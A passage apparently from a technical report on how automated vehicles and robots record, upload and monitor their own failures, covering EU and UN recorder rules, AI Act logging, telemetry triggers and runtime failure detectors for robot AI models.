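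The main text does not specify how many entries the recorder must hold, but a footnote mentions that the UN's working party on automated vehicles was considering 2,500 time stamps, to correspond to six months of use. That is about 14 a day, enough for a few trips on which the system switches on and off and occasionally requests help. When the memory is full, the recorder deletes the oldest entries first.

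In a car with both kinds of recorder, an investigator can read the two records together. Suppose the event list shows an unplanned request for the driver to take over at 08:14:03, the driver overriding the system by braking at 08:14:05 and a crash trigger at 08:14:06. The crash data add the car's speed and the state of the brake during those seconds. The combined record shows that the driver took control shortly before the impact and had little time to prevent it, whereas a simpler record might show only that a human was driving when the car crashed.

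The record gives only a broad category of reason for a change of control. "Unplanned event", for example, could mean a missing lane marking, heavy rain or a lorry shedding its load. The record does not explain why the system steered or braked as it did. An emergency manoeuvre produces the same entry whether the system braked for a child or for a shadow it mistook for one, and the recorder does not have to keep the sensor data engineers would need to replay the decision.

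Regulation 157 was also written for cars with a driver available, so it does not cover a robotaxi without one. IGARR's *United Nations* (2025) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved guidance on data storage for automated driving systems in 2025. A newer UN regulation covers automated driving more broadly.

The United States has no matching federal requirement. In its 2026 rule, NHTSA rejected a request to adopt IEEE 1616.1, an engineering standard for this kind of recorder, because the request went beyond what the agency had proposed. The law behind the rule concerned only how long a recorder should capture data before a crash. NHTSA is helping to write a global technical regulation on automated driving that may include these recorders. If the United States votes for the regulation, NHTSA must begin rulemaking to consider the requirements but need not adopt them.

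### Robots and other machinery

European Union law comes closer to requiring a record of decisions for factory robots than for cars. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

The regulation requires a machine to be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, at any time and in an easily accessible form. The machine must also collect evidence when someone intervenes in its software or changes the software or its configuration, with or without permission. Its control system must support a tracing log of data about interventions and of each version of safety software loaded after the machine goes on sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload.

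Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy must also record data on their safety-related decision-making when software performs a safety function. They must keep the data for one year.

This last duty could help explain why a machine acted, but its scope is narrow. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. In the warehouse example, the check that approved the load would probably qualify. The model that estimated the weight and chose the lifting speed might not, if it was used only to move crates. The robot could then comply with the regulation while recording the approval but nothing about the wrong weight estimate it acted on.

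The record might also omit a worker pressing the pause button. Elsewhere in the regulation, "intervention" seems to mean gaining access to the machine's software or connected hardware, which is different from stopping the machine while it works.

The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is also unclear which AI models count. A robot that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly fits. But many robots run a model that the developer trained earlier and whose behaviour changes only when someone installs an update, and a manufacturer could argue that the one-year duty does not apply to them. These provisions also don't set a sampling rate, a file format or a list of required observations, so two manufacturers could both comply and leave investigators with very different evidence.

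The recorded data are also restricted to one purpose, which is to show that the machine conforms to the regulation's safety requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They are therefore meant for checking products, and any use in investigating accidents is incidental.

The regulation excludes motor vehicles and aircraft that have their own EU safety rules, machines designed specifically for military or police purposes, and household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. The last exclusion would cover a robot vacuum cleaner, but it is less clear whether it covers a humanoid robot sold for housework. Home robots work around children and without safety fences, so it would be unfortunate if they had weaker recording duties than a robot arm in a factory.

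### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its own logging duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, including data protection law, can change the period.

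For most systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain. An exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces. Its logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A security robot that identifies passers-by could therefore have more precise logging duties than a robot arm that could injure someone.

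A machine can come under these duties because its AI has a use that the Act lists as high-risk, as with the security robot. It can also come under them because the AI is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess that product.

Cars and aircraft also appear in the Act's annex of product laws, but in a separate part. If AI is high-risk because it belongs to one of these products, Article 2(2) exempts it from most of the Act, including the logging articles. EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. This is because these sectors already have their own approval systems, and a second one would overlap with them. An automated car's recording duties therefore come from vehicle law, such as Regulation 157, and the AI Act adds little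 until lawmakers change that law. The Act could still cover an AI system inside a vehicle if the system has a listed high-risk use.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also changed how the Act treats machinery. In the 2024 version, the logging articles applied directly to machinery. Now a factory robot's recording duties may depend more on the Machinery Regulation than on Article 12. The Machinery Regulation duties described above come from the version in force on 29 May 2026, before the Omnibus.

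### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry a broader recorder, equivalent to an aircraft's flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and relevant internal state data. They called it ethical because they thought it would be wrong to operate robots among people without a way to investigate accidents, not because the recorder would judge whether the robot had behaved well.

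In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published, for discussion, a first draft of an open standard for recorders in social robots, which are designed to interact with people. The recorder can be a separate device or software. It stores what the robot sensed, how it moved and its control decisions, so that investigators can study near misses as well as accidents. These records cover much of what the vehicle recorders leave out. None of the laws described here requires a robot to carry such a recorder.

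The design is better suited to robots that follow written rules, because the recorder can store their decisions in a form that people understand, such as "person within one metre, so stop". If a robot runs on a vision-language-action model that outputs no reasons for its movements, the recorder could still store the motor commands and camera images for engineers to replay.

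## Sending data off the machine

A recording on board is little help to a remote team until the machine sends it. Telemetry is the data a machine sends to a remote party. A machine with several cameras produces far more data than a mobile network can easily carry, so most footage stays on board until newer footage overwrites it.

### How much data a car produces

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a system with 13 cameras but gives no data rate for them. Suppose each camera produces a fairly modest 5 megabits per second of compressed video. Together they would produce 65 Mbit/s, or about 29 GB an hour, and a car that drives 16 hours a day would record 468 GB. Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). At these rates, the present fleet would record about 1.9 petabytes (1.9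 million GB) a day, and the larger one 9.4 petabytes.

A hosted agent's transcript is much smaller. A million tokens of text take up about 4 MB, and the car's cameras produce that much data in half a second.

The car's total would be much higher without compression. Raw video comes to about 300 GB an hour even at the low resolution of 720p, according to Data Center Frontier's *Rolling Zettabytes*. FleetOwner (2017) reported an Intel executive's prediction that a self-driving car would need 4 terabytes for about an hour and a half of driving. That is around 90 times the hourly rate assumed here, so any single figure for the data a car produces should be treated with some caution.

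The next table shows how long the same car would take to send a 30-second clip from all 13 cameras (about 244 MB) and a full day of video. The mobile and underwater speeds are assumptions. The other two are advertised speeds, which real connections may not reach.

| Connection | Speed | 30-second clip | Full day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater acoustic modem | 10 kbit/s | 54 hours | 12 years |
| Public mobile network | 10 Mbit/s | 3 minutes | 4 days |
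| Private 5G network for robots | 200 Mbit/s | 10 seconds | 5 hours |
| Short-range wireless link at a dock | 10 Gbit/s | 0.2 seconds | 6 minutes |

Mobile operators built their networks mainly for downloads, while robots mostly need to upload. Pipeline's *Cellular Neural Networks Key to Monetising the Humanoid Workplace* gives this as a reason why humanoid robots currently have to process their data on board. However, ZTE and China Telecom offer a private 5G system that guarantees each robot 200 Mbit/s for uploads, according to GSMA's *5G-Advanced Facilitates Multi-Robot Collaboration*. That would be enough to stream all 13 cameras continuously.

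Storing the footage would still cost money. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing one day of video from 4,000 cars would cost about $37,000 a month. If the company kept all its video for a year, the monthly bill would reach about $13.7 million by the end of that year.

Even if transmission and storage were free, people could not watch everything a large fleet records, so a company would have to choose what to look at. Tesla's fleet generates 500 years of driving data every day, according to EVBase's *Tesla Unveils Advanced AI and Simulation Tools*, an account of a company presentation in 2025. Watching that at normal speed would take more than half a million people working eight-hour days.

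### From the camera to a software update

When a car brakes hard for a plastic bag, the video is already in a rolling buffer, which always holds the most recent footage. According to *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021), when their memory is full, some crash recorders overwrite the oldest data and others stop recording, which loses the newest. Neither method takes into account how valuable the lost data might be. Tesla's dashcam can lose footage both ways. It continuously overwrites footage that the owner has not saved, and it cannot save more once saved clips fill the USB drive, according to Tesla's *USB Drive Requirements for Recording Videos*.

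To keep the bag footage, the car needs a trigger, a condition under which the software saves or sends data. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) describes one design. One component stores the vehicle's current signals, such as its speed. A second tests the condition, for example whether the car is slowing at more than 6 metres per second squared, each time relevant new data arrive, up to a set frequency. A third supervises all the active triggers. When the condition is true, the car saves the clip and may add details such as the time and the signals involved. A language model writes the conditions, which could make it easier to add a trigger soon after engineers learn of a new kind of failure.

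The clip can be short because the buffer already holds the seconds before the braking. Tesla's robotaxis send safety clips of up to 30 seconds after a serious event such as a collision or airbag deployment, according to the company's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* says that a video clip may be several megabytes and that the company collects clips "only in limited scenarios".

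Clips of that size can go over the mobile network. Larger recordings usually wait until the machine returns to its base. At some depots, workers remove the discs from vehicles and load them into equipment at a nearby data centre. EdgeConneX's *Data Ingest for Autonomous Fleets* describes this practice and the company's plan to replace it with stations where vehicles charge and upload at the same time. Figure's humanoid robot, the Figure 03, has a 10 Gbit/s wireless link so it can upload data at its dock during shift breaks.

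A machine can also send a small summary of everything and keep the details in case someone asks for them. openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, divides each drive into one-minute segments. For each segment, it keeps the full log and camera video alongside a thinned-out log and a low-resolution video. According to *Logging*, a page of its documentation, the smaller files can upload quickly over a slow connection and are enough for most analysis. An engineer who later learns of a problem can use them to look back at drives that no trigger flagged, though the car may have already deleted the full versions.

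After the upload, the company stores the clip and labels what it shows. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop in which a neural network labels camera and lidar data, an automated check tests the quality of the labels, and the results are used to train the next model. The car may have braked because it mistook the plastic bag for a solid object. If the labelling network makes the same mistake, the new model will learn to brake for bags too, so people probably need to check at least some of the labels.

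Engineers then work out why the car braked, test a correction and send it to the fleet. This can take weeks, as it did with Waymo's school-bus fault.

### Choosing what to send

*A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) argues for selecting data on the vehicle. Dangerous events are rare, so a company that records everything and filters it afterwards pays to store and label a lot of routine driving. However, a filter on the vehicle must run on a computer with limited memory and power.

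*From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) sorts triggers by what they respond to. Rule-based triggers fire when a raw signal, such as acceleration, crosses a limit. Semantic triggers detect something a person would recognise, such as a cyclist. Error-based triggers compare what happened with what the system predicted. One version is shadow mode, in which driving software runs in the background without controlling the car and engineers compare its choices with the driver's actions. Each trigger in the table below tends to miss a particular kind of event.

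| Trigger | When it saves data | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | The car slows faster than a set limit | Cases where the car should have braked but did not |
| Human takeover | A person takes control | Mistakes the person did not notice, and machines with nobody supervising |
| Model uncertainty | The software's confidence falls below a limit | Confident mistakes |
| Shadow-mode disagreement | The background software would have acted differently | Mistakes that the driver and the software share |
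| Random sampling | At times chosen by chance | Most rare failures, unless the sample is very large |

A trigger for sending data can miss crashes, as Tesla's did. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers an investigation of Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision. Tesla largely received crash data only when an airbag, seat-belt tensioner or other explosive safety device fired. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. That figure is only a rough guide to how many crashes Tesla missed, because it covers all makes of car and leaves out the other devices. But NHTSA did find Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had not reported.

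A Tesla also needed a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. The most violent crashes are probably the most likely to break the antenna, so even some severe crashes could go unreported. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so Tesla's telemetry, though incomplete, was still more than many of its competitors had.

Police records cannot fill the gap completely. NHTSA estimates, which Tesla cites in its safety reporting, suggest that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

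Failures without a crash are even harder to catch. The Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses may not have braked hard or registered enough uncertainty to set off a trigger. A semantic trigger could have saved data from every encounter with a school bus, whatever the car did, but engineers would have known to set one only after someone found the first case.

A company needs a random sample to estimate how many failures its triggers miss, however many triggers it adds. Suppose a fleet drives a million one-minute segments and its triggers flag 2,000 of them. Reviewers find 100 failures in the flagged segments, which the company might take for the total if it stopped there. They then watch 5,000 of the unflagged segments, chosen at random, and find five more failures. That rate of 0.1% suggests about 1,000 failures among the 998,000 unflagged segments, so the triggers would have caught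 only about one failure in 11. The estimate is rough because it rests on five cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 320 to 2,330 missed failures.

The sample would require fairly little data transfer and review time. At the rates assumed earlier, 5,000 segments would total 2.4 terabytes, about what one car records in five days, and reviewers would have 83 hours of driving to watch. OpenAI similarly checks a random sample of the activity that its probes have cleared.

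Random samples usually miss rare faults. If cars average 30 km/h, a fault that appears once every 100,000 km affects about one in 200,000 one-minute segments, and a random sample of 5,000 segments has only a 2.5% chance of including it. Monitoring therefore needs triggers to find rare events and random samples to estimate how much the triggers miss.

The sample also has to represent the whole fleet. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the company needs a customer's consent before it collects camera recordings for fleet learning, its term for improving the software with customers' data. Requiring consent protects privacy, but drivers who agree may use their cars differently from those who refuse. Machines that rarely connect to a network would be missing from the sample too.

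### Who receives the data

Waymo operates its cars and develops their driving software, so it both receives the footage and can correct the fault. Tesla develops the driving software for cars its customers own, and it keeps a direct connection to many of those cars.

Responsibility for a factory robot is often divided between the factory, the robot's manufacturer, the suppliers of its parts and the developer of its AI model. The factory usually controls the recordings. It can use fleet software such as Foxglove's, which uploads files that match a chosen pattern and lists the others for staff to fetch later, as Foxglove's *Manage data* explains. Whether anyone else gets the files depends on contracts and what the factory is willing to share.

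This can keep evidence from the people who need it. In the earlier warehouse example, a robot dropped a crate because its model underestimated the weight. The factory would know about the dropped crate, and the gripper's supplier might receive a report of lost suction, but the model's developer, who could correct the estimate, might hear nothing.

### Models that run on the robot

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action model that works without a data network, partly for places with "intermittent or zero connectivity". Its successor followed in July 2026 and is so far available only to trusted testers, so Google DeepMind at least knows who has access.

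It is harder to know what companies do with the data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card describing the model's design and limits, reports safety tests done before release. It recommends adding other safeguards, including a reasoning model that considers whether an action is safe and controllers that prevent collisions. It doesn't mention telemetry or any monitoring of the model in use.

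The accompanying software tools, Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK*, include a library for logging robot data, a command to upload data to the developer's service, and commands to train a model and download the result. Google DeepMind can therefore see the examples that a tester uploads to adapt a model to a new robot. This adaptation takes fewer than 200 examples, according to the company's product page. The robot might then work for years, but nothing in the software's published description indicates that it automatically sends back recordings of that work.

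According to Google's *Access to Experiment with Gemini Nano Program Additional Terms of Service*, a phone running Gemini Nano, a small model, processes prompts and replies entirely on the device and does not send them to Google's servers. The service may still contact those servers from time to time. These terms don't cover robots, but they show that a developer may treat not receiving usage data as a privacy benefit.

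Some robots combine a hosted model with a local one. The Safari tools include an agent that uses Google's hosted Gemini Live service to hold a conversation and choose tools, one of which can pass an instruction to the robot. The provider of such a service could log the request to "put the knife in the drawer" but might never receive the motor commands that followed. It could still refuse a dangerous request if the robot was online and its owner had not replaced the hosted model with a local one.

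### Machines with poor connections

A machine in a remote mine or field may be out of range for hours, and an underwater vehicle for longer, because radio waves travel only a short distance through seawater. Such machines can store their recordings and upload them when they return, and they may be able to send short messages while they are away. A 200-byte alert with a fault code and a position takes less than a fifth of a second over the underwater modem in the earlier table, compared with 54 hours for the clip.

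Engineers have to decide in advance which faults get a code, so these messages, like any trigger, can miss faults they didn't anticipate. They also have to choose how much storage to install. A machine that recorded as much as the robotaxi and stayed out for a week would need about 3.3 terabytes. A machine with less storage should give priority to unusual events and also keep a random sample of ordinary operation, because a simple rolling buffer could overwrite a failure from the first day before the machine got back. If an underwater vehicle never comes back, its short messages may be the only evidence of what went wrong.

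A machine at a mine or farm with a good private network may be able to send more data than a home robot on a slow broadband line. A poor connection delays software fixes to the machine as well as recordings from it. An operator may know about a fault from other machines but be unable to correct it on one that is out of range.

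## Detecting failures on the machine in real time

A machine that is out of communication range, or that moves too fast for a person to intervene, has to detect its own failures. It does this with runtime monitors, which are software or hardware that checks the system while it operates. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues describe instrumentation that measures some property of the system and a monitor that compares the measurement with an acceptable range. If the measurement falls outside that range, the monitor can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback, such as braking. The researchers argue that neural networks need runtime monitoring because developers cannot write a test for every change in lighting or equipment, whereas a monitor checks the inputs the network actually receives.

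Most robots need more than one monitor. The fastest monitors measure simple quantities, such as speed, which do not show whether the task is going well. Monitors that do assess this are slower and less reliable.

### Limits that do not depend on the AI

An industrial robot arm usually has a safety controller that is separate from the software that plans its movements. The controller measures the speed of the joints, and sometimes the force on them, and cuts power to the motors within milliseconds if either exceeds a limit. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to standards such as ISO 10218, under which engineers analyse the hazards and decide how reliable each safety function must be. ISO/TS 15066, a later specification for robots that work beside people, lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate.

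Speed limits are effective because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg carries 5 joules at 1 metre per second and only 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. But these limits apply regardless of the task, so they would not prevent the knife handover described earlier.

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to a whole controller. A complex controller, such as an AI model, normally runs the machine, with a simple controller as backup. Engineers have analysed the backup thoroughly, and it may be able to do little more than brake. A switch gives control to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe.

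For example, a warehouse cart that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. The switch checks the distance to the nearest obstacle 20 times a second. Between two checks, the AI could accelerate the cart at up to 1 metre per second squared, so the cart could reach 2.05 metres per second and travel about 10 centimetres. It would then need 1.05 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act when a stationary obstacle is about 1.15 metres away, and earlier if the brakes take time to respond.

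The engineers can trust this arrangement without understanding the AI, as long as they trust the simple controller, the switch, the brakes and the sensor that measures the distance. However, the simple controller has to be safe in every state the machine may reach. Such a controller is fairly easy to build for a cart, which can stop, and much harder for a two-legged robot carrying a hot pan down a staircase.

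### Rules about signals over time

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of events. Engineers can write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time, and a program can then check them automatically. One rule for a robot arm might be:

G (d < 0.5 → F[0, 0.3] (v < 0.25))

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest person, and v is the arm's speed in metres per second. G means "at every moment", and F[0, 0.3] means "at some moment in the next 0.3 seconds". The rule is that, at every moment, if a person is less than half a metre away, the arm must be moving slower than a quarter of a metre per second at some moment in the next 0.3 seconds.

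The monitor can also calculate the margin by which the arm meets the rule. If a person comes within range and the arm slows to 0.22 metres per second in time, the margin is 0.03 metres per second. If the margin shrinks from one encounter to the next, engineers can look for the cause before the arm breaks the rule.

A formal rule enforces exactly what its author wrote, which may differ from what the author meant. The rule above lets the arm slow for an instant and speed up, as long as it slows once more within 0.3 seconds. A better version would require it to stay slow. The rule is also only as reliable as the measured distance. For many everyday requirements, such as folding a towel properly, nobody knows how to write a formula over sensor signals.

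### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to detect when the robot's situation differs from those in its training data, since learned models are less reliable there. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals of this for vision-language-action (VLA) models. The first is how far the model's internal features lie from those it produced on its training data. The second is how much successive plans differ. Many of these models plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so their plans overlap. If two plans contain different movements for the same moment, the robot is probably behaving erratically. Neither signal requires examples of failure.

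Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, explain why it is useful to detect failures without training on examples of them. Even on the simple task of putting a square part on a peg, their robot failed in many ways, such as dropping the part early, dropping it late or leaving it tilted. Their method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. In its best version, a network learns to convert observations from those runs into values that resemble standard random noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce values far from zero, and the sum of their squares is the failure score.

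The researchers tested the method on robots controlled by models that had learned individual tasks by imitating people. Such models are narrower than a VLA. Calculating the score took about 0.04 seconds per step. An earlier method, which compares 256 possible plans at each step, took 1.45 seconds, which was too slow for the researchers to try on their real robots.

### Setting the alarm threshold

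A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, which many of these detectors set by conformal prediction. Engineers collect successful runs that they did not use for training and note the highest score in each. If they have 99 such runs and will accept false alarms in 5% of successful runs, they set the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 scores.

This works because, if a new successful run resembles the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of places 96 to 100, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. In general, with n runs and a target false-alarm rate α, engineers set the threshold at the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The scores can follow any distribution, and ties can only lower the false-alarm rate.

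The method needs at least 19 calibration runs to meet a 5% target, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score among them. With 12, even the highest score leaves a 1 in 13 chance, or 7.7%, that a new run will score higher. Xu and colleagues had hundreds of calibration runs for most of their simulated tests, but in one real-robot test they set the width of the threshold band from only 12. The 5% is an average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have collected. With 99 runs, the true rate for any one threshold typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points.

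Scores often rise and fall during normal work, for instance when a gripper closes, so a constant threshold may be too strict at one moment and too lax at another. Xu and colleagues vary the threshold over the run. *FailureSpot* (2026) does too, and bases its threshold on successful runs.

All this assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. If brighter lighting raised the scores so much that the median successful run reached the threshold, half of the successful runs would cause an alarm. If the lighting lowered the scores instead, alarms would become rare and the monitor would miss more failures, which is worse because people might not notice.

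Xu and colleagues saw the first problem on their real robots. They crumpled a towel that was usually flat, or replaced a white towel with a green one, and kept the thresholds from ordinary conditions. Most methods became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure. The robot finished some of those runs, but often slowly or jerkily, so the researchers suggest that some of the alarms may have been justified. The thresholds worked better in simulation, where the researchers instead moved a camera 10 centimetres mid-run.

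Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random scores could meet the 5% target while detecting about 5% of failures.

### Detectors that read the model's internal state

A detector that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure suits a robot with one job, but not a VLA model, which is supposed to handle new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) therefore trains a small network on both successful and failed runs. The network takes the model's internal features just before they become movements and produces a failure score, adding less than a millisecond per step. The idea is that failures on different tasks produce similar internal features, so a detector trained on some tasks may work on others.

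*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such detectors often learn what a failed run looks like after the failure. The paper's detector, VLA-TuG, trains on the part of each failed run before the failure. It also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. The table compares it with the two earlier detectors.

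| | FAIL-Detect | SAFE | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and tasks | 4 simulated tasks; 2 on a real two-armed robot (folding a towel, cleaning up a spill) | 18 simulated tasks; 13 on a real arm, such as closing a drawer | 228 simulated tasks; 8 real ones |
| Detection | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot | Ranking accuracy on new tasks of 78% in simulation and 64% on the real arm | Met its targets for early detection and false alarms in every test with a certified threshold, on familiar tasks |
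| False alarms in new conditions | Nearly every run in some real-robot tests, against a 5% target | Above target in 3 of 5 test settings | Within target in 40–86% of tests with a certified threshold |
| Warning time | Usually before a successful run would have ended | Often before the moment at which a person would have intervened | Up to 30% better on a measure of early detection than the strongest learned rival |

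The three sets of figures are not directly comparable. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. A score of 76% could mean 57% detection with 5% false alarms, or 90% detection with 38% false alarms. FAIL-Detect's figures come from whichever scoring method did best in each test, so an engineer who had to choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower figures. Ranking accuracy, which researchers call ROC-AUC, is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing would achieve 50%.

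SAFE's 64% on new real tasks is therefore a modest result, though it was the best of the methods in that comparison. The same detector reached 87% on real tasks it had trained on, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to those tasks. In one simulated setting, it predicted 40% of the failures after the very first step, when the robot had hardly moved. It was probably recognising difficult tasks or starting positions, since nothing could yet have gone wrong. That could be useful for deciding whether to start a task, but it is different from detecting a failure in progress, such as a cup slipping.

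VLA-TuG addresses a weakness in the usual calibration by choosing a threshold that must meet two targets, one for false alarms and one for failures detected in time. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of tests, compared with 0–21% for earlier detectors, but users still cannot rely on the stated false-alarm rate when they give the robot new tasks.

Researchers also measure warning time in different ways. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses the fraction of a run that has passed when the alarm comes, which helps to compare detectors but does not show whether the alarm left enough time to act. Podolinsky and colleagues compare the time of the alarm with the time at which a person judged that the robot had failed or needed help. SAFE's researchers used similar labels and found such moments hard to define. A robot that freezes may recover or stay stuck, and one that keeps missing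 an object has no single moment of failure.

### Slower checks on the task as a whole

A general vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, can look for problems that none of the faster monitors can represent. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) includes one for comparison. It receives recent camera frames and a question about whether the robot is in a failure state, then answers yes or no with a short reason. In principle, such a model could flag a knife within a toddler's reach or a robot putting a phone in the dishwasher.

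Such a model takes much longer to run than a small network, and one hosted elsewhere would also need a connection. It suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether the robot is making progress. According to *VLA-Scope* (2026), an earlier system called Sentinel uses such a model this way and detects erratic movement with a faster check of successive plans.

Questioning a model repeatedly also gives it more chances to make an error. The monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* counts a run as failed if the model reports a failure in any frame. If the model were wrong about 1% of frames, and the errors were independent, the monitor would raise a false alarm in 63% of successful runs of 100 frames. Errors in neighbouring frames are usually related, so the real figure would be lower, but engineers still need to calibrate the false-alarm rate over whole runs.

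Some newer monitors try to predict the effect of a movement before the robot makes it. *ReAP* (2026) estimates how a proposed action would change the scene and how close the result would be to known failures. If the prediction is fast and accurate enough, it could be used to block dangerous actions before they start, while most of the other learned detectors can react only after signs of failure appear.

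### When most alarms are false

Suppose a robot fails at one task in 1,000, and its monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful tasks, which would be a very good result for the detectors described above. In 1,000 tasks, the monitor raises on average 0.9 real alarms and 49.95 false ones (5% of 999), so only about 1.8% of its alarms are real.

Published tests do not show this problem because the robots in them fail often. OpenVLA, one of the models in SAFE's simulated tests, completed only 53.7% of its tasks. At that rate, 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The table shows how this share changes for a monitor that detects 90% of failures.

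| How often the robot fails | Real alarms, with 5% false alarms | Real alarms, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 46% of tasks | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% |

As a robot gets better, a larger share of its alarms are false unless the monitor improves too. A robot that did 200 tasks a day and failed at one in 1,000 would stop needlessly about ten times a day and fail once every five days. People working beside it would probably learn to dismiss the alarms, or turn the monitor off.

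It can still make sense for the robot to act on them. The monitor causes about 55 false alarms for each failure it catches, so stopping makes sense if catching one failure is worth more than 55 unnecessary stops. Preventing a dropped sock isn't worth that many stops, but preventing a serious burn is, provided that the stop comes in time and is itself safe. The stranded robotaxis in Wuhan show that stopping is not always safe.

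Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this tradeoff in simulation. They saved the robot's state at many points in each run and restarted from there to see what different responses would have achieved, for a total of 128,340 restarts. When the response is to stop and start again, they derive a break-even false-alarm rate, which in simplified form is:

f = p / (1 − p) × S / C

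Here p is the share of runs that fail, S is the average saving per failed run from stopping early (counting missed failures as zero), and C is the loss from a false alarm, including the reset and the repeated attempt. If the monitor's false-alarm rate is above f, the robot would do better without it.

Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. One simple monitor, which the researchers had tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, left the robot worse off than if it had never stopped. In one of their main sets of tests, the robot failed in 66 of 481 runs, or about 14%. If it failed in only one run in 1,000, and false alarms and failures were about as harmful as in the tests, the acceptable false-alarm rate would fall to a few hundredths of 1%.

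These losses consist of time and resets. Every failure in the simulation ended when the robot ran out of time, and nobody could get hurt. The figures therefore apply better to a robot that sorts blocks than to one that pours boiling water. If S included injuries, many more false alarms would be acceptable.

The same restarts show that an alarm's usefulness depends heavily on what the robot can do next. Only 14 of those 66 failures had a point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded. When the robot could also run a short scripted recovery, in which it paused, released the object and drew back, the number rose to 34. The other 32 had no such point, so even a perfect alarm would probably not have rescued those attempts with these two responses. In some other settings, the scripted recovery made matters worse.

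A sensible design would probably match the response to the strength of the evidence. A breach of a force limit justifies cutting the power at once. If a learned detector gives a high score, the robot might only slow its arm, or draw it back and look again, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false. If doubt remains, the robot can call a person. VLA-TuG predicts the kind of failure, which may help the robot choose a response, because a bad grasp and a blocked path need different corrections.

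Requiring two monitors to agree would also reduce false alarms. If a second monitor had the same 90% and 5% rates, and its errors were unrelated to the first's, the two would raise an alarm together on 81% of failures and 0.25% of successes. About 24% of these joint alarms would be real, compared with 1.8% of the alarms from one monitor.

### Monitors that share the model's errors

The assumption that the errors are unrelated often fails, most obviously when the robot and its monitor share a sensor. If glare hides a person from the camera that guides the robot, a monitor that uses the same camera will miss the person too.

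Suppose the robot's model misses a person in one encounter in 1,000, and the monitor, tested separately, catches 90% of such misses. The two together should miss a person once in 10,000 encounters. But if 40% of the model's misses come from glare in the camera they share, the monitor catches none of those and 90% of the rest. It then fails to catch 46% of the model's misses, and the two together miss a person about once in 2,200 encounters.

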